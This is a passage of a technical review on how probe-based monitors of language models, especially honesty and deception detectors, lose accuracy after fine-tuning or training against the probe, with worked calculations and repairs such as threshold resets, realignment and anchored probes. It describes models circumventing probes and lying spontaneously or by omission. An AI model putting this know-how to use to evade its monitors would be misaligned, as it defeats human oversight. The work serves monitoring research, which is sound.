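If a model passes at level 2 but not at level 1, the information is still in the layer but the deployed monitor misses it. Fel and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-9B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines numbers to reach a target. A file the model had been told not to read contained the exact target. In one version, the penalty for opening the file passed gradients through the probe. By update 150, the original probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) had fallen from 0.98 to 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. A refitted linear probe still reached 0.97–0.98. Without refitting, it would have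 looked as if the model had almost stopped representing the forbidden act.

A nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, can find information that no weighted sum recovers. But it may compute the property from simpler features, so its success is weaker evidence about how the model represents the property. If a model passes only at level 3, the property is no longer linearly readable at that layer.

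Fel and colleagues produced such a case in an image classifier by removing, at layer 9, the difference between the average activations for land and water backgrounds. The original probe's AUROC fell to 0.44 and a refitted linear probe reached only 0.59, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Linear probes worked again within two layers, so the model also passed at level 4. They found little sign of this in their language models. After long training to avoid harmful answers, a nonlinear probe beat a refitted linear one by only 0.02 to 0.04, about as much as in a model trained without the penalty.

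However, switching to an old monitor at another layer does not reliably work. When training passed gradients through a probe at layer 19, original probes at other layers from about layer 6 onwards also lost accuracy.

At level 5, a separate model reads the text, so success does not show that anything is readable inside the trained model. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used this kind of monitor in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. They trained Llama models on conversations in which an assistant could disclose or hide sensitive information, and scored the answers with a probe on a frozen copy of the original model. They also fitted a probe on the trained model's own activations, and the rate of undetected deception was the same, within the variation between training runs. However, the frozen copy could read the sensitive information in the prompt.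 It would not have the relevant information if the lie were about something only the trained model had learned.

### Rotation and shift

A small calculation shows how the first two levels can come apart. Suppose a probe's scores average +1 for dishonest answers and −1 for honest ones, and vary normally around these averages with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between a random dishonest score and a random honest one then averages 2, with a standard deviation of √2. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

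Φ(2/√2) = Φ(1.41) = 0.92

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

Now suppose training rotates the encoding by 60 degrees. Along the original direction, the averages shrink by a factor of cos 60°, to +0.5 and −0.5. They are only 1 apart, so the original probe's AUROC falls from 0.92 to Φ(1/√2) = 0.76. A refitted probe measures along the new direction, where the averages are still 2 apart, so its AUROC is still 0.92.

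The angle alone does not determine how much the original probe loses. In one of Fel and colleagues' runs on harmful answers, the difference-of-means direction turned by about 50 degrees, but the original probe's AUROC fell only from 0.87 to 0.84. This can happen if training adds a new component to the encoding and leaves the old one in place. For example, if the dishonest average moved from (1, 0) to (1, 1.2) and the honest one from (−1, 0) to (−1, −1.2), the direction between them would turn by 50 degrees, but a probe that uses only the first coordinate would still have an AUROC of 0.92.

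Next, suppose training adds 1 to every score without rotating anything. The averages are now 2 and 0, and the AUROC stays at 0.92 because the ranking is the same. But if the monitor raises an alarm for any score above 0, the share of honest answers it flags rises from 16% to 50%. The original probe passes at level 1 when judged by AUROC, but it needs a new threshold before anyone can use it as an alarm.

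Balanced accuracy depends on the threshold, so it can fall because the encoding rotated or because the scores shifted. In this example it drops from 84% to 74% even though the ranking is intact. The fall to 0.57 in Countdown therefore doesn't by itself show how much each contributed.

Real monitors usually have stricter thresholds, because honest answers far outnumber lies. In the example, a threshold of 1.33 flags only 1% of honest answers and catches 37% of dishonest ones. Adding 1 to every score raises false alarms to 9% and detection to 75%. Subtracting 1 lowers detection to 9%, but may look like an improvement because it almost eliminates false alarms.

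### When the ranking survives and the threshold fails

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured how often a monitor's operating point (its false-alarm rate and detection rate at the chosen threshold) shifts when a developer replaces a model with its successor. The probes in the study detect harmful requests rather than dishonesty, but they are linear and face the same problem.

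Shire and Kim fitted each probe on one public model, set the threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and applied both unchanged to the model's successor. They tested 16 model updates, two of them on two datasets, for a total of 18 comparisons. The models had up to 9 billion parameters. Each result is an average over five probes and 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts into one set for choosing the threshold and another for testing it. They say a monitor "fails closed" if its false-alarm rate at least doubles and "fails open" if the rate falls to half or less.

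Most of the first nine comparisons were between a base model, trained only to predict text, and its chat version. The threshold failed closed in eight of the nine. The other nine comparisons covered newer releases of chat models and single steps of post-training, and the threshold failed closed in two of them and open in one. The type of update may not explain the difference, because the first group used raw prompts and nearly all of the second used prompts in chat format.

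False alarms rose most when Mistral-7B v0.1 was replaced by its chat version, from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC fell by only 0.0058, from 0.9170 to 0.9112, and did not change by more than that in any of the 18 comparisons. Detection rose from 40% to 79%, much as in the invented example with a shift of +1, but the extra alarms would still burden users. At layer 16, the share of harmless prompts flagged in XSTest, a set of safe requests that sound dangerous, rose from 5% to 48%.

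The monitor that failed open was the one on Mistral's chat model, when version 0.2 replaced version 0.1. Its false alarm rate fell to about a twentieth of what it had been, and its detection rate fell from 74% to 37%, but its AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. Duan counted a monitor as stale if its AUROC dropped by at least 0.05 or ended below 0.70, and none of the 18 monitors met either criterion.

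Usually the spread of the scores changed as well as their average. Shire and Kim tested whether these two changes in the benign scores could account for the new false-alarm rates. In 63 tests across layers of the second group, a calculation using both came within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change 90% of the time, compared with 73% using only the average. A wider spread increases false alarms because a strict threshold lies in the tail of the distribution. Moving every score 1.5 times as far from the benign average leaves the AUROC unchanged but raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 6%.

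This kind of failure is easy to repair. The developer runs the stored benign prompts through the new model and resets the threshold, which requires no new labels. In the first nine comparisons, this brought the false-alarm rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The detection rate may still be lower than before. After the first Mistral update, the monitor caught 35% of harmful prompts with the reset threshold, compared with 40% before the update.

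Another repair is realignment, which uses unlabelled text to map the new model's activations back to the old model's. Duan recommends trying it before retraining a stale probe with labels. In Shire and Kim's tests, realignment preserved the AUROC but often left the false-alarm rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5, so a developer would still need to check the threshold.

### The label problem in refitting

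Stored prompts work for a harm monitor because a harmless request stays harmless whichever model receives it. But the correct honesty label depends on what the model believes, which training can change.

Old texts may also differ from what the trained model writes. Fel and colleagues tested the refitted Countdown probe by running the original model's transcripts through the trained model. They found that the trained model still separates these old examples, but its own misbehaviour may look different. A refitted honesty probe therefore needs examples of the trained model's own dishonesty, and someone has to identify those examples.

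Training can make deceptive answers harder to recognise. Hollinsworth and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge 200 answers from Llama-3.1-8B before training and 200 after training with a detector set to catch only 70% of lies. They used two prompts, the stricter of which also counted partial concealment as deception. Before training, GPT-4o labelled 23.5% of answers deceptive with the looser prompt and 30% with the stricter one. After training, the figures were 57.5% and 74%. A human annotator who could not see these labels read the 33 answers from the trained model that were labelled deceptive only with the stricter prompt, and found 28 of them deceptive.

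The trained model often misled by leaving things out or changing the subject. When asked whether a museum's collection was ready for a gala, it praised a new desk and did not mention that a prized vase was probably counterfeit. The looser judge labelled this answer truthful. A probe refitted on that judge's labels would learn to treat such answers as honest, and a test set labelled by the same judge would not reveal the mistake.

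Some labels depend on beliefs and goals that nobody can observe, so better judges won't settle every case. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers currently lack the examples they need to evaluate detectors of strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice may have learned a reflex, with no aim of making Alice believe anything. Telling such a reflex from strategic deception requires experiments, such as changing what the listener appears to know and checking whether the model adapts.

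A prompt can also change the belief that a researcher wants to compare with the model's answer. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very difficult to get Gemini to stop claiming this. They think the prompt may have changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case it would be wrong to label its answers as lies. Telling Gemini to pretend to be Qwen had a different effect. In another test, Gemma 3 27B gave a wrong answer to a question about viruses and then told the user that it had done so deliberately. A researcher who looked only at the wrong answer would label this as deception, despite the admission.

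Some researchers label deception using the model's written reasoning, which occasionally states a plan to mislead. Smith and colleagues consider this useful for current models, but it labels all unstated deception as honest. If further training makes the model less likely to write down its plans, this method will mislabel more of its lies just when the developer needs accurate labels to refit the monitor.

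### Lies that nobody asked for

Instructed lies are easy to produce and label, so a developer could collect new ones after every update. It is less clear whether a probe fitted or tested on such lies also detects spontaneous ones.

Hollinsworth and colleagues' detector had an AUROC of 0.94 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.98 on Llama-3.3-70B. But more than 90% of the deceptive answers in the test set came from prompts that told the model to deceive, so the overall AUROC is a poor measure of how well the detector catches other lies. The researchers then compared each deceptive answer with the truthful answer to the same prompt. The detector scored the deceptive one higher in 90–100% of pairs when the model was told to lie, but in only 53–72% when it lied spontaneously. At the threshold used, it flagged 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger model's.

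Hollinsworth and colleagues do not take this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the lies it missed were subtle. In one, a logistics assistant admitted, in nearly the same words as the truthful answer, that packages containing explosives had passed its checks. The detector scored the two answers almost identically, and it is debatable whether the first was a lie at all.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) reports a smaller gap in Llama-3.1-70B. Luikham elicited spontaneous lies with scenarios that gave the model a reason to deceive but no instruction to, and used GPT-4.1 Mini to label the answers. A probe fitted on instructed lies had an AUROC of 0.918 on spontaneous ones, compared with 0.981 for a probe fitted on spontaneous lies. Transfer from spontaneous to instructed lies gave an AUROC of 0.999. Probes that also had to identify the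 type of deception transferred badly. After training on instructed examples, they correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions.

Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two answers to the same prompt, whereas Luikham's AUROC pools answers from different scenarios, so differences between the scenarios may have helped the probe. Still, Luikham's results suggest that spontaneous lies are worth collecting. They also show that the choice of token matters, because a probe fitted on spontaneous lies scored only 0.604 at the last token of the prompt, before the model had begun to answer.

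### What a readability claim should state

A claim that honesty is still readable after training should specify the monitoring level, the data and the threshold. If the developer refitted the probe, the claim should also state who labelled the new examples and whether the trained model wrote them.

The data a probe is fitted on affect false alarms as well as missed lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues also fitted probes to the activations of Qwen models on MASK and applied them to the conversations about sensitive information, in which humans or other models had written the answers. A threshold that caught 90% of lies flagged more than 30% of the truthful answers. Von Klinski and colleagues note that a truth probe fitted on bare factual statements can struggle in chat. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* recommends that organisations decide which kinds of deception worry them and build probes for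 those.

A complete claim might read: "The original probe, at layer 19, has an AUROC of 0.93 on lies that the trained model told without being instructed to. Its threshold was set before training so that it flagged 1% of honest answers. At that threshold, it now flags 4% of honest answers and catches 60% of the lies." A reader given only the AUROC could not tell that the false-alarm rate had quadrupled.

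## How ordinary fine-tuning moves the signal a probe reads

Most of the training a model receives after a developer fits a probe has other goals, such as following instructions better or refusing dangerous requests, and its objective doesn't include the probe's score. This training can still shift the encoding that the probe reads, a change called drift. For an honesty probe, the practical questions are how much drift reduces the probe's accuracy and whether a developer can restore that accuracy without labelling new lies.

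### Twelve routine updates

Duan fitted logistic-regression probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and applied them unchanged after twelve kinds of update to the models. Five were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. Six came from three low-rank adapters, which trained the model to follow general instructions, to refuse unsafe requests, or to rewrite text without personal information. Duan tested each adapter both attached to the model and merged into its weights. The twelfth was QLoRA, which trains an adapter on a quantized model.

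The design had 2,880 cells, with four things to detect, six layers and five probes for each combination. Three of the quantization methods were available only for Qwen, which left 2,520 cells.

Quantization had little effect on AUROC. Depending on the family of methods, AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 0.8% to 3.3% of cells, and it never ended below 0.70. After fine-tuning, drops of that size occurred in 43% of cells with ordinary adapters and 54% with QLoRA, and about one cell in seven ended below 0.70. Merging an adapter made almost no difference, so the losses seem to come from the change in weights rather than from how the developer runs the model. The median loss after fine-tuning was only about 0.04 to 0.06, so the worst losses came from particular combinations of monitor and layer.

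| Monitor | What it detects | Median AUROC before | Fell by 0.05 or more | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Personal details in the text | 0.848 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmfulness | Harmful requests | 0.946 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High stakes | High-stakes situations, in synthetic prompts | 0.983 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Refusal-compliance | Unsafe requests among safe ones that resemble them | 0.993 | 7.9% | 0% |

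The rates in the table cover all twelve updates. Quantization caused only 16 of the 768 large drops, so more than 80% of the privacy cells must have had a large drop after fine-tuning. Duan suggests that personal details are a narrow, surface-level property, which may lie along low-variance directions that training easily displaces. Two of the seven fine-tuning conditions also directly retrained how the model handles such details. The privacy probes were also the weakest before the updates, which may matter because monitors that worked better beforehand failed less often afterward.

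The four monitors mostly detect properties of a request or a text that someone else wrote, and none measures honesty. Duan's main experiment applies them at the last token of the prompt, but an honesty probe usually has to read the model's own response. In a small check on 12 cells, probes on the response lost 0.082, compared with 0.030 for probes on the prompt. If this holds more widely, honesty probes could degrade more than the main results suggest.

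Duan refitted probes on the updated models in 42 cells, and the median refitted probe regained 98% of the AUROC that the original had lost. The models still encoded the property linearly, but the original probe's direction no longer matched it.

### Truth after post-training

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared truth probes across the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and two models trained from it, one with supervised fine-tuning alone and the other Meta's finished Instruct model. Each prompt showed four statements marked TRUE or FALSE and then a new one for the model to judge. They computed a difference-of-means direction from the last-token activations on five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth.

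On the Instruct model, the direction from the base model did about as well as the Instruct model's own. Its accuracy ranged from 2.3 percentage points lower, on statements about animals, to 3.8 points higher, on Spanish-English translations. For the model with only supervised fine-tuning, the gap was never more than 2.2 points. Adding the base model's direction to the later models' activations also changed their verdicts just as well as adding their own directions. Results were similar for Mistral-7B.

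Du and colleagues then tried the same with refusal, defining the refusal direction as the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests. The Instruct model refused 98% of harmful requests. It refused only 1% when they removed its own refusal direction from its activations, but still refused 95% when they removed the base model's direction instead. This is plausibly because encoding truth already helps a base model predict text, whereas a chat model learns most of how it responds to harmful requests in later training.

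This seems to conflict with Duan's results, in which the refusal-compliance monitor was the most stable of the four. But that monitor only has to recognise unsafe requests, and Duan started from models that had already learned to refuse them, whereas Du and colleagues tested whether a direction from a base model could control refusals. A direction can lose its influence on the output and still separate safe from unsafe requests.

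The truth results are the most direct evidence on honesty, and they are encouraging. But the researchers supplied the statements, which were simple facts that the models had no reason to lie about. It is harder to say whether a probe trained on the original model would recognise the fine-tuned model's own deceptive answers.

Fine-tuning a model on falsehoods should be a more demanding test. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, made two copies of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters. One copy learned correct answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, and the other learned plausible wrong ones. A new linear probe distinguished the activations of the "honest" copy from those of the "dishonest" one with an AUROC of 1.000 in four of the models and 0.9997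 in the fifth. Before fine-tuning, the best probes for distinguishing correct from incorrect answers had reached AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.84.

Any two fine-tuned copies of a model differ in their weights, and a probe that compares them can pick up this difference. A probe's success at telling honest copies from dishonest ones therefore doesn't by itself show that training a model to give wrong answers makes its dishonesty easier to read. As a control, Zolfaghari also fine-tuned pairs of models on random subsets of data unrelated to honesty, and probes told those pairs apart almost perfectly too, from the first layer onwards. The direction that separated the control models was almost orthogonal to the one that separated the honest and dishonest copies, so the two signals differ. However, removing the control direction still made the honesty probes somewhat less confident.

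In four of the models, the probes scored above 0.99 on exam questions from a different benchmark, but in all five they scored between 0.52 and 0.59 on reworded TruthfulQA questions. A probe for dishonesty should do well on both. Developers can avoid training a probe that only tells two models apart by taking both the honest and the dishonest examples from the same model. Zolfaghari did not test probes from before the training on the trained models, so the study doesn't show how much worse an existing honesty probe would perform.

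### Large rotations with small losses

A probe can keep working after an update even if the encoding it reads has moved a long way. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, measured both the movement and its effect on accuracy, though for harmful requests rather than honesty. The probes, trained on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, learned to separate safe and unsafe prompts that share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?"

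Tsatsos applied each probe unchanged to two models derived from its base model. One was the developer's chat version. The other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by distillation, which here means fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples prepared with a stronger model.

The difference-of-means direction turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC of the original probes changed by −0.011 to +0.027. On prompts from a different source, the AUROC changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

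Part of the explanation is that the new models separated the two kinds of prompt slightly better. The original probe's AUROC fell by 0.011, from 0.908 on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to 0.897 on the distilled model. A probe fitted on the distilled model reached 0.930, which is 0.033 higher than the original probe, but the improvement in the model hid most of that gap. After instruction tuning of Qwen2.5-14B, the original probe improved from 0.899 to 0.926, while a refitted probe reached 0.951. A developer who compares only the original probe's scores before and after an update will miss this kind of loss.

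The direction in which the encoding turned explains the rest. As in the earlier example of a 60-degree turn, rotation alone would shrink the separation along the original probe's direction by the cosine of the angle. In the distilled Llama model, the angle was 35 degrees, and cos 35° is 0.82. The refitted probe's AUROC of 0.930 corresponds to Φ(1.48), so by this rule the original probe should have scored Φ(0.82 × 1.48), or about 0.89. It scored slightly higher.

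Across the four distilled models, the original probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles. A probe is sensitive only to movement along its own weight vector, and some of the rotation was probably in other directions.

Distillation turned the harm direction and directions unrelated to safety by a similar amount. Tsatsos built 38 of these comparison directions from labels such as whether a prompt begins with "How".

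Some of the stability may come from the prompts themselves. On the prompts from a different source, a classifier given only the text scored 0.640, not far below the weakest probe's 0.669. A prompt's wording is the same for every model, so a probe that partly detects wording is partly measuring something that fine-tuning doesn't change. A probe for what a model believes gets less stability from this.

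### Near chance within 1,500 steps

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports a much more severe case. Dingeto fitted probes to small language models to detect the content of a text, then continued training the models. In all three runs, the probes were performing close to chance within 1,500 steps. Probes also failed completely when moved between models trained the same way from different random starting points.

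The information the probes read was still in the activations. Dingeto ran the same texts through both models in each pair and fitted an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) from one model's activations to the other's. The fit used about 7,000 pairs of activations and no labels, and the map restored the probes' performance in all nine cases.

When restricted to a pure rotation, the map recovered only about half of the lost accuracy. To recover nearly all of it, the map also had to stretch or skew the activations in somewhere between 16 and 64 dimensions. The training had therefore changed the distances and angles between activations as well as rotating them.

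In another experiment, Dingeto found a genuine loss of information. An extra training term had made the presence of certain common words highly readable in Pythia-160M, a small open model. Dingeto then fine-tuned the model on ordinary text without that term, fitting new probes along the way. The new probes' AUROC for these words fell from 0.98–0.99 to 0.83–0.85 within 250 steps. After 2,000 steps it was about 0.80, barely higher than in a model never trained with the extra term.

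For words that the extra term had never covered, the AUROC stayed at about 0.81 throughout. Ordinary training therefore preserved the readability it had produced itself but lost most of what the extra term had added. If this applies to honesty, a truth encoding that helps the model predict text is fairly likely to survive further training, but one that a developer has deliberately strengthened may fade unless the developer keeps reinforcing it.

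### Why some probes survive and others fail

The amount of training is a poor guide to how much a probe's performance will drop. Distillation on 800,000 samples barely reduced the performance of Tsatsos's probes. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, fine-tuning Qwen models on just 256 or 512 examples of refusals lowered standard probes' scores by between 0.05 and 0.10. This happened even though the probes were trained on the same collection of safe and unsafe prompts for which Duan had found probes to be most stable.

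The total movement of the activations is more informative, but only when it is small. Quantization is designed to preserve what the model computes, so it leaves the activations nearly where they were. Tsatsos also looked at several models that had gone through reinforcement learning alone. Their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of the base model, which was too little change to test a probe on. After distillation, the similarity was between 0.79 and 0.96, yet the probes still worked. A probe may therefore fail after a large movement, but it won't always.

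The choice of layer probably explains some of the disagreement. Tsatsos picked the layer where safe and unsafe prompts were easiest to separate, and Du and colleagues picked the one where truth seemed most strongly encoded. Duan tested six fixed layers, regardless of how well the property could be read from them, and found that QLoRA did the most damage in the middle ones. If a layer's signal is already weak, a smaller loss is enough to make a probe there useless.

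Which tokens a probe reads may also matter. Duan's probes read only the last token of a chat prompt, where the model is about to begin its reply, so fine-tuning on replies is likely to directly change what the model computes there. Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of plain text, which would dilute any change specific to the final token.

The studies also tested different concepts and used different kinds of probe. A broad distinction already present in the base model, such as true against false, is likely to shift less than one the fine-tuning is meant to change. Du and colleagues used difference of means, whereas Duan used logistic regression, which can give weight to directions with little variance. Small shifts along those directions could distort the probe's score.

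This suggests that a truth probe at a well-chosen layer will often keep working after ordinary instruction tuning, at least on plain statements. There is much less reason to expect this of a probe for deceptive intent, because post-training shapes how an assistant treats its user and may change how the model represents that relationship.

Neither the amount of training nor the angle of rotation predicts the damage well, so Tsatsos recommends testing the original probe on the new model. This requires labelled examples, and a developer with many monitors may not be able to test them all. Duan trained a predictor to identify which monitors would fail, using only information available before anyone tests the updated model, such as the monitor's accuracy, its layer and the type of update. If a developer can recheck 30% of cases, choosing those with the highest predicted risk catches up to 38 percentage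 points more of the large drops in performance than simpler methods do. On a model it had not been trained on, the predictor ranked cases only slightly better than a table of past averages.

### Repairing the old probe without labels

The affine map that restored Dingeto's probes is also a practical repair, and Duan tested it on larger models. The developer needs the old model, the new model and a collection of texts without labels. Each text goes through both models, which gives a pair of activations, h_old and h_new, from the same layer and token. Least squares then finds the matrix A and the vector c that make the following sum over all pairs as small as possible:

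Σ ‖A h_new + c − h_old‖²

From then on, the monitor converts each new activation to A h_new + c before the original probe scores it.

The earlier probe, with weights (2, −1) and constant −1, gave a true statement at (3, 1) a score of 4 and a false one at (1, 2) a score of −1. If fine-tuning changes every activation (x, y) to (y + 1, 2x), the true statement moves to (2, 6) and scores −3, while the false one moves to (3, 2) and scores 3, so the probe gets both wrong.

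In two dimensions, three pairs of activations are enough to work out how to undo the change, provided they do not lie on a line. This does not require labelling any statement as true or false. Here, halving the second number gives x, and subtracting 1 from the first gives y. This turns (2, 6) back into (3, 1) and (3, 2) back into (1, 2), which restores the old scores.

Real activations need many more pairs. Each activation in Qwen2.5-Math-7B has 3,584 numbers, so determining an unrestricted affine map takes at least 3,585 pairs. Unlabeled text is easy to get, so this is rarely an obstacle, but the developer must have kept a copy of the old model or its saved activations.

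Some algebra shows the limits of the method. The repaired score is

w·(A h_new + c) + b = (Aᵀw)·h_new + (w·c + b)

where Aᵀ is the transpose of A. The right-hand side is an ordinary linear probe on the new activations, with weights Aᵀw. Realignment is therefore a way of finding a new linear probe without labels, and it cannot recover a property that no linear probe can read. It would have been no help with the words that became unreadable in Pythia-160M.

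In Duan's experiment, 111 of 216 cells needed repair, and realignment repaired all of them by a generous standard: regaining half of the lost AUROC or getting back above 0.70. But the monitors that had lost the most AUROC recovered almost completely. Privacy probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15, and the best maps brought them back to 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. When Duan shuffled the pairs, so that the map matched activations from different texts, the probes did much worse than with no repair. The repair therefore depends on comparing how the two models represent the same text.

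Neither Duan nor Dingeto tried this on an honesty probe. The map is most accurate along directions in which the texts' activations vary. If nearly all the texts are sincere, true statements, their activations may hardly vary along the direction the honesty probe uses, which would make the map less reliable there. To increase that variation, a developer could add true and false statements, instructed lies and role-play to the collection. These examples need no labels, because the map only has to match each text with itself.

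Changes in belief are harder to deal with. If fine-tuning makes the model believe a false statement, the old activation represents disbelief and the new one represents belief, but the fitting procedure treats the difference as drift. A few such statements among thousands would have little effect. If they made up much of the collection, the map could learn to translate the new model's belief into the old model's disbelief, which would make the probe wrong about other statements. It is safer to fit the map on subjects that the fine-tuning did not cover.

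### Measuring activations against anchors

Instead of repairing a probe after each update, a developer can try to give it inputs that change less. *Relative Representations* does this with a fixed set of example texts, which it calls anchors. It describes an activation by its angle to the activation of each anchor:

angle = arccos(h·a / (‖h‖ ‖a‖))

With anchors at (1, 0) and (2, 2), for instance, the activation (0, 3) has coordinates 90° and 45°. With 300 anchors, every activation becomes a list of 300 angles, regardless of how many dimensions the model's activations have. An anchored probe is a linear probe on these angles. The preferred version joins the activations from several layers into one long vector before measuring the angles, which avoids having to choose one layer.

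After the refusal training described above, these anchored probes lost between 0.033 and 0.042 on Qwen2.5-3B, while standard probes lost between 0.080 and 0.098. On Qwen2.5-7B, the anchored probes lost at most 0.012, while standard probes lost between 0.048 and 0.081. The anchored probes were at least as accurate as standard probes before the training.

The researchers conclude that the improvement does not come mainly from cancelling rotations. Rotating all the activations leaves the angles between them unchanged, but this helps only if the developer also runs the anchors through the updated model, so that they rotate too. For the figures above, the researchers encoded the anchors once, with the original model. Encoding them again after the update made little difference in some settings and made things worse in others. On Qwen2.5-3B with 512 training examples, for instance, the average loss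 with QLoRA rose from 0.033 to 0.058.

Combining layers may matter more. Anchored probes that used a single layer did better than standard probes on the smaller model but generally worse on the larger one, by up to 0.13. The standard probes in this comparison also read one layer each, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the anchors and how much from reading six layers together.

Anchors also let a probe work on an unrelated model, provided that both models process the same anchor texts. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have activations of the same length, but a standard trivia probe moved from one to the other performed at chance. Anchored probes transferred well between them. On multiple-choice questions from the exam benchmark MMLU, probes for the correct answer averaged an AUROC of 0.96 on models they were not fitted on, the same as probes fitted on those models.

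Results were worse on TruthfulQA, where the right answer often contradicts a popular belief. Transferred probes averaged 0.73 when there were two answers to choose from, while anchored probes fitted on the model itself reached 0.89. Much of the gap came from Llama-3.2-3B, which answered these questions least accurately. Its own probe worked well, but every probe from another model performed close to chance. A transferred anchored probe can therefore miss information that is linearly readable in the new model, so a developer still needs some labelled examples from that model to check whether the probe works.

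## Why penalising a direction makes the model encode the concept elsewhere

Ordinary fine-tuning moves a concept's encoding only as a side effect. Penalising the encoding directly has a more predictable result, because the penalty blocks one way of representing the concept while the rest of the training objective may still reward the model for using the concept. Fel and colleagues worked out where the model encodes the concept in that case, first in networks small enough to analyse on paper and then in an image classifier. They call the result circumvention rather than "obfuscation", because "obfuscation" suggests an intent to conceal and gradient descent produces the effect without one.

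### Removing a direction from a small network

The simplest of these networks has an encoder, which turns the input into an activation, and a linear head, which computes the output from that activation. A projection between them removes one direction from the activation and stays fixed while the rest of the network trains. The projection stands in for a very strong penalty on the activation's component along that direction, because such a penalty would also force the component to zero.

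Suppose the input consists of a core feature c, which the developer wants the model to use, and a concept x, which the developer doesn't want it to use. Each is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the correct output is c + x. The trained encoder stores them separately, as h₁ = c and h₂ = x, and the head adds them, so the output is always correct.

Now the projection sets h₂ to zero before the head receives it. The output becomes c, so the error (output minus correct answer) is −x. As training continues, gradient descent adjusts each encoder weight according to how a small change in that weight would affect the loss.

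The weight that writes x into h₂ no longer affects the output, so the weight's gradient is zero and its value stays at 1. The old encoding therefore remains in the encoder's activation, but nothing after the projection receives it.

The weight k that writes x into h₁ starts at 0 but does affect the output. For squared loss, its gradient is the error times the head's weight on h₁ times x, which is −x × 1 × x = −1 for every example. With a step size of 0.1, the first step raises k to 0.1. The error is then −0.9x, so the next step adds 0.09. If the head stays fixed, k reaches 0.65 after ten steps and approaches 1, where the output is c + x again.

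The same calculation works for longer activations. Write w for the head's weights and Pw for the part of w that remains after removing the same direction. One step of gradient descent changes the vector along which the encoder writes x by

−(step size) × Pw × average(error × x)

Pw is not zero, because the head reads the core feature through it. The average is not zero, because the output has just lost its dependence on x. Both are already large when the projection is applied, so the new encoding grows quickly from the first step, then more slowly as the error shrinks. The new encoding grows along Pw, the direction the head already uses for the core feature.

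When placed after the projection, the original probe uses only h₂, which is now always zero. Once k reaches 1, a refitted probe can use h₁ = c + x, which gives an AUROC of 0.875 if ties count as half. In a wider network, the refitted probe can do better by using other parts of the activation to subtract c from h₁. Fel and colleagues tested this in a small residual network that predicts a yes-or-no label from six core features and one concept. Within 100 steps after they applied a fixed projection, a refitted linear probe predicted the concept almost perfectly.

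Removing the concept a second time hurts performance more, because the concept now shares a direction with the core features. In the two-number example, a new projection that removes h₁ would leave the head with no information. In the residual network experiment, a model that ignored the concept could have reached an accuracy of 0.608. When Fel and colleagues fitted and applied a new projection during the first 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to between 0.42 and 0.56. Later in training, the directions moved apart, and a new projection left accuracy at 0.57 to 0.60.

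The model regains its reliance on the concept more slowly if the core features can partly replace it. In a simplified, exactly solvable version of the two-layer model, Fel and colleagues gave the concept a correlation of 0.95 with a combination of core features. If training stops when only 2% of the initial rise in the loss remains, the model's reliance on the concept is at 53% of its original level. It would be at 86% if the concept were unrelated to the core features. Training to the end restores reliance fully in both cases.

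In a residual network, each layer adds its correction to a running sum, so part of the gradient passes directly to earlier layers. Training therefore pushes every layer before the projection to rebuild the concept. Only the last of these layers has output weights that receive no gradient along the removed direction, so earlier layers can still write the concept back in. This fits the finding that training against a probe at layer 19 also damaged the original probes at much earlier layers.

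### Penalising what the output depends on

A projection removes the concept from the activation whether or not the model uses the concept. Fel and colleagues instead propose a reliance penalty, which penalises the model when its output depends on the concept. For example, a model that screens job applications could still represent an applicant's gender, as long as changing this part of the activation did not change the applicant's score.

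To define the penalty, they split the model at one layer. Everything up to that layer is the encoder, which produces an activation z, and everything after it is the readout, which turns z into a score s(z). The penalty is the average of ν², where ν measures how much the score responds when the activation moves along the concept direction v. Training minimises the task loss plus λ times this penalty, where λ sets its strength. Fel and colleagues compare several ways of measuring ν, including these two:

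Gradient: ν = ∇s(z)·v

Gradient × Input: ν = (∇s(z)·v)(z·v)

∇s(z) lists how fast the score changes with each number in the activation. If s(z) = 3z₁ + 2z₂ and v = (0, 1), then ∇s(z)·v = 2, so the Gradient penalty is 4 for any activation. For z = (1, 0.5), the Gradient × Input version gives ν = 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the penalty is 1.

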